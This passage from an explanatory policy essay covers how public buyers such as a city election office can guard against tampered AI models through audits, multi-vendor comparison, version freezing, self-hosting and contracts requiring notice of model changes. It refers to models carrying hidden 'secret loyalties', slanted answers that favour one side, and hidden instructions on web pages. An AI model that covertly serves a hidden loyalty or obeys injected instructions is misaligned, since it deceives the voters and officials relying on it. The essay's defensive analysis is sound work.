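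New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks a company against its safety framework would look for a secret loyalty only if the framework listed secret loyalties as a risk. Developers could add this risk to their frameworks voluntarily, or a state could require them to.

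Ordinary consumer law may fill part of the gap. A US company that breaks a promise not to let advertisers influence its model's answers could face a claim for deceptive practices, but only if someone found out.

### Exclusion and its alternatives

Because the law requires so little, buyers have to write most of their protection into their purchase contracts. The courts' disagreement is relevant here too, because under both statutes it matters whether a measure milder than exclusion would work. Lin found no sign that the department had considered any alternative, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

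Suppose a city's election office wants a chatbot to answer voters' questions about a referendum. It could exclude any vendor it distrusts, which would protect it from that vendor's future changes to the model but not from changes made by the vendor it chooses instead. Exclusion is expensive for an agency that already depends on a product. The Federal Communications Commission estimated that replacing Chinese equipment in smaller American telephone networks would cost about $5 billion, and Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion.

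Excluding a supplier can also cut off security fixes. When the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, it also barred the company from sending updates to American customers after 29 September. Shortly before the deadline, many customers found that an automatic update had replaced Kaspersky with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky said it had told them by email. It made the switch using the same power over customers' computers that had worried the government.

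The effects can also spread beyond the order's legal scope. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, in the California case, the government said military contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even to write software for a national security system under a general licence. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers still advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. An agency that merely dislikes a vendor's terms can usually let the contract end, but the Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the department had turned to a rarely used law instead of ordinary procurement channels.

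The election office could instead buy from several suppliers and compare their answers. If two models describe the bridge's costs evenly and the third always favours the builder, staff know which one to investigate. They can also switch suppliers quickly. The office would have to pay for connecting and testing each model, and each vendor is another possible source of tampering. If three vendors each had an independent 2% chance of serving a tampered model, the chance that at least one did would be about 6%, although each model would reach only a third of voters if the office divided voters equally among them. Agreement among the models is limited reassurance, because they may have learned the same bias from similar data.

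Freezing a model's version keeps an audit result valid for longer. The office could test a model in May and keep the same weights and prompt until the vote, but if somebody tampered with the model before May, freezing it would preserve the slant. Freezing for a few weeks does little harm. Over several years the model falls behind, and the D.C. Circuit's remark about amber applies. A frozen model also misses training that would help it resist hidden instructions on web pages. The software around the model still needs security fixes, which the office could install without changing the weights. It could then repeat its main tests.

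A vendor that hosts the model may refuse to keep an old version available for long. Self-hosting solves this problem and stops the vendor from making silent changes, as it did for Claude Gov once the department or its contractor had the model. The buyer then needs its own processors, security staff and schedule for fixes. Few vendors of closed models will give a city office their weights, so the office would probably have to choose an open model and test it for biases from its original training. The office would also take on the risk of tampering by its own staff.

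The cheapest remedy is a contract that requires the vendor to announce any change to the weights, prompt, router or filters a set number of days in advance. The vendor could make urgent security fixes without advance notice but would have to report them within a day. It could also promise to keep old versions for investigators and help the customer leave, as Anthropic repeatedly offered to do for the department. The office would have to read the notices and decide which ones justify a new test, and long notice periods would delay improvements.

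A vendor that intends to deceive its customers will ignore a clause requiring notice of model changes, but the clause still reduces what the customers have to prove. Crypto AG's customers would have had to prove sabotage. With a notice clause, an election office would only have to show that the model had changed without warning, which signed records of the running version could establish. It could then cancel the contract before the vote and leave the question of motive to investigators.
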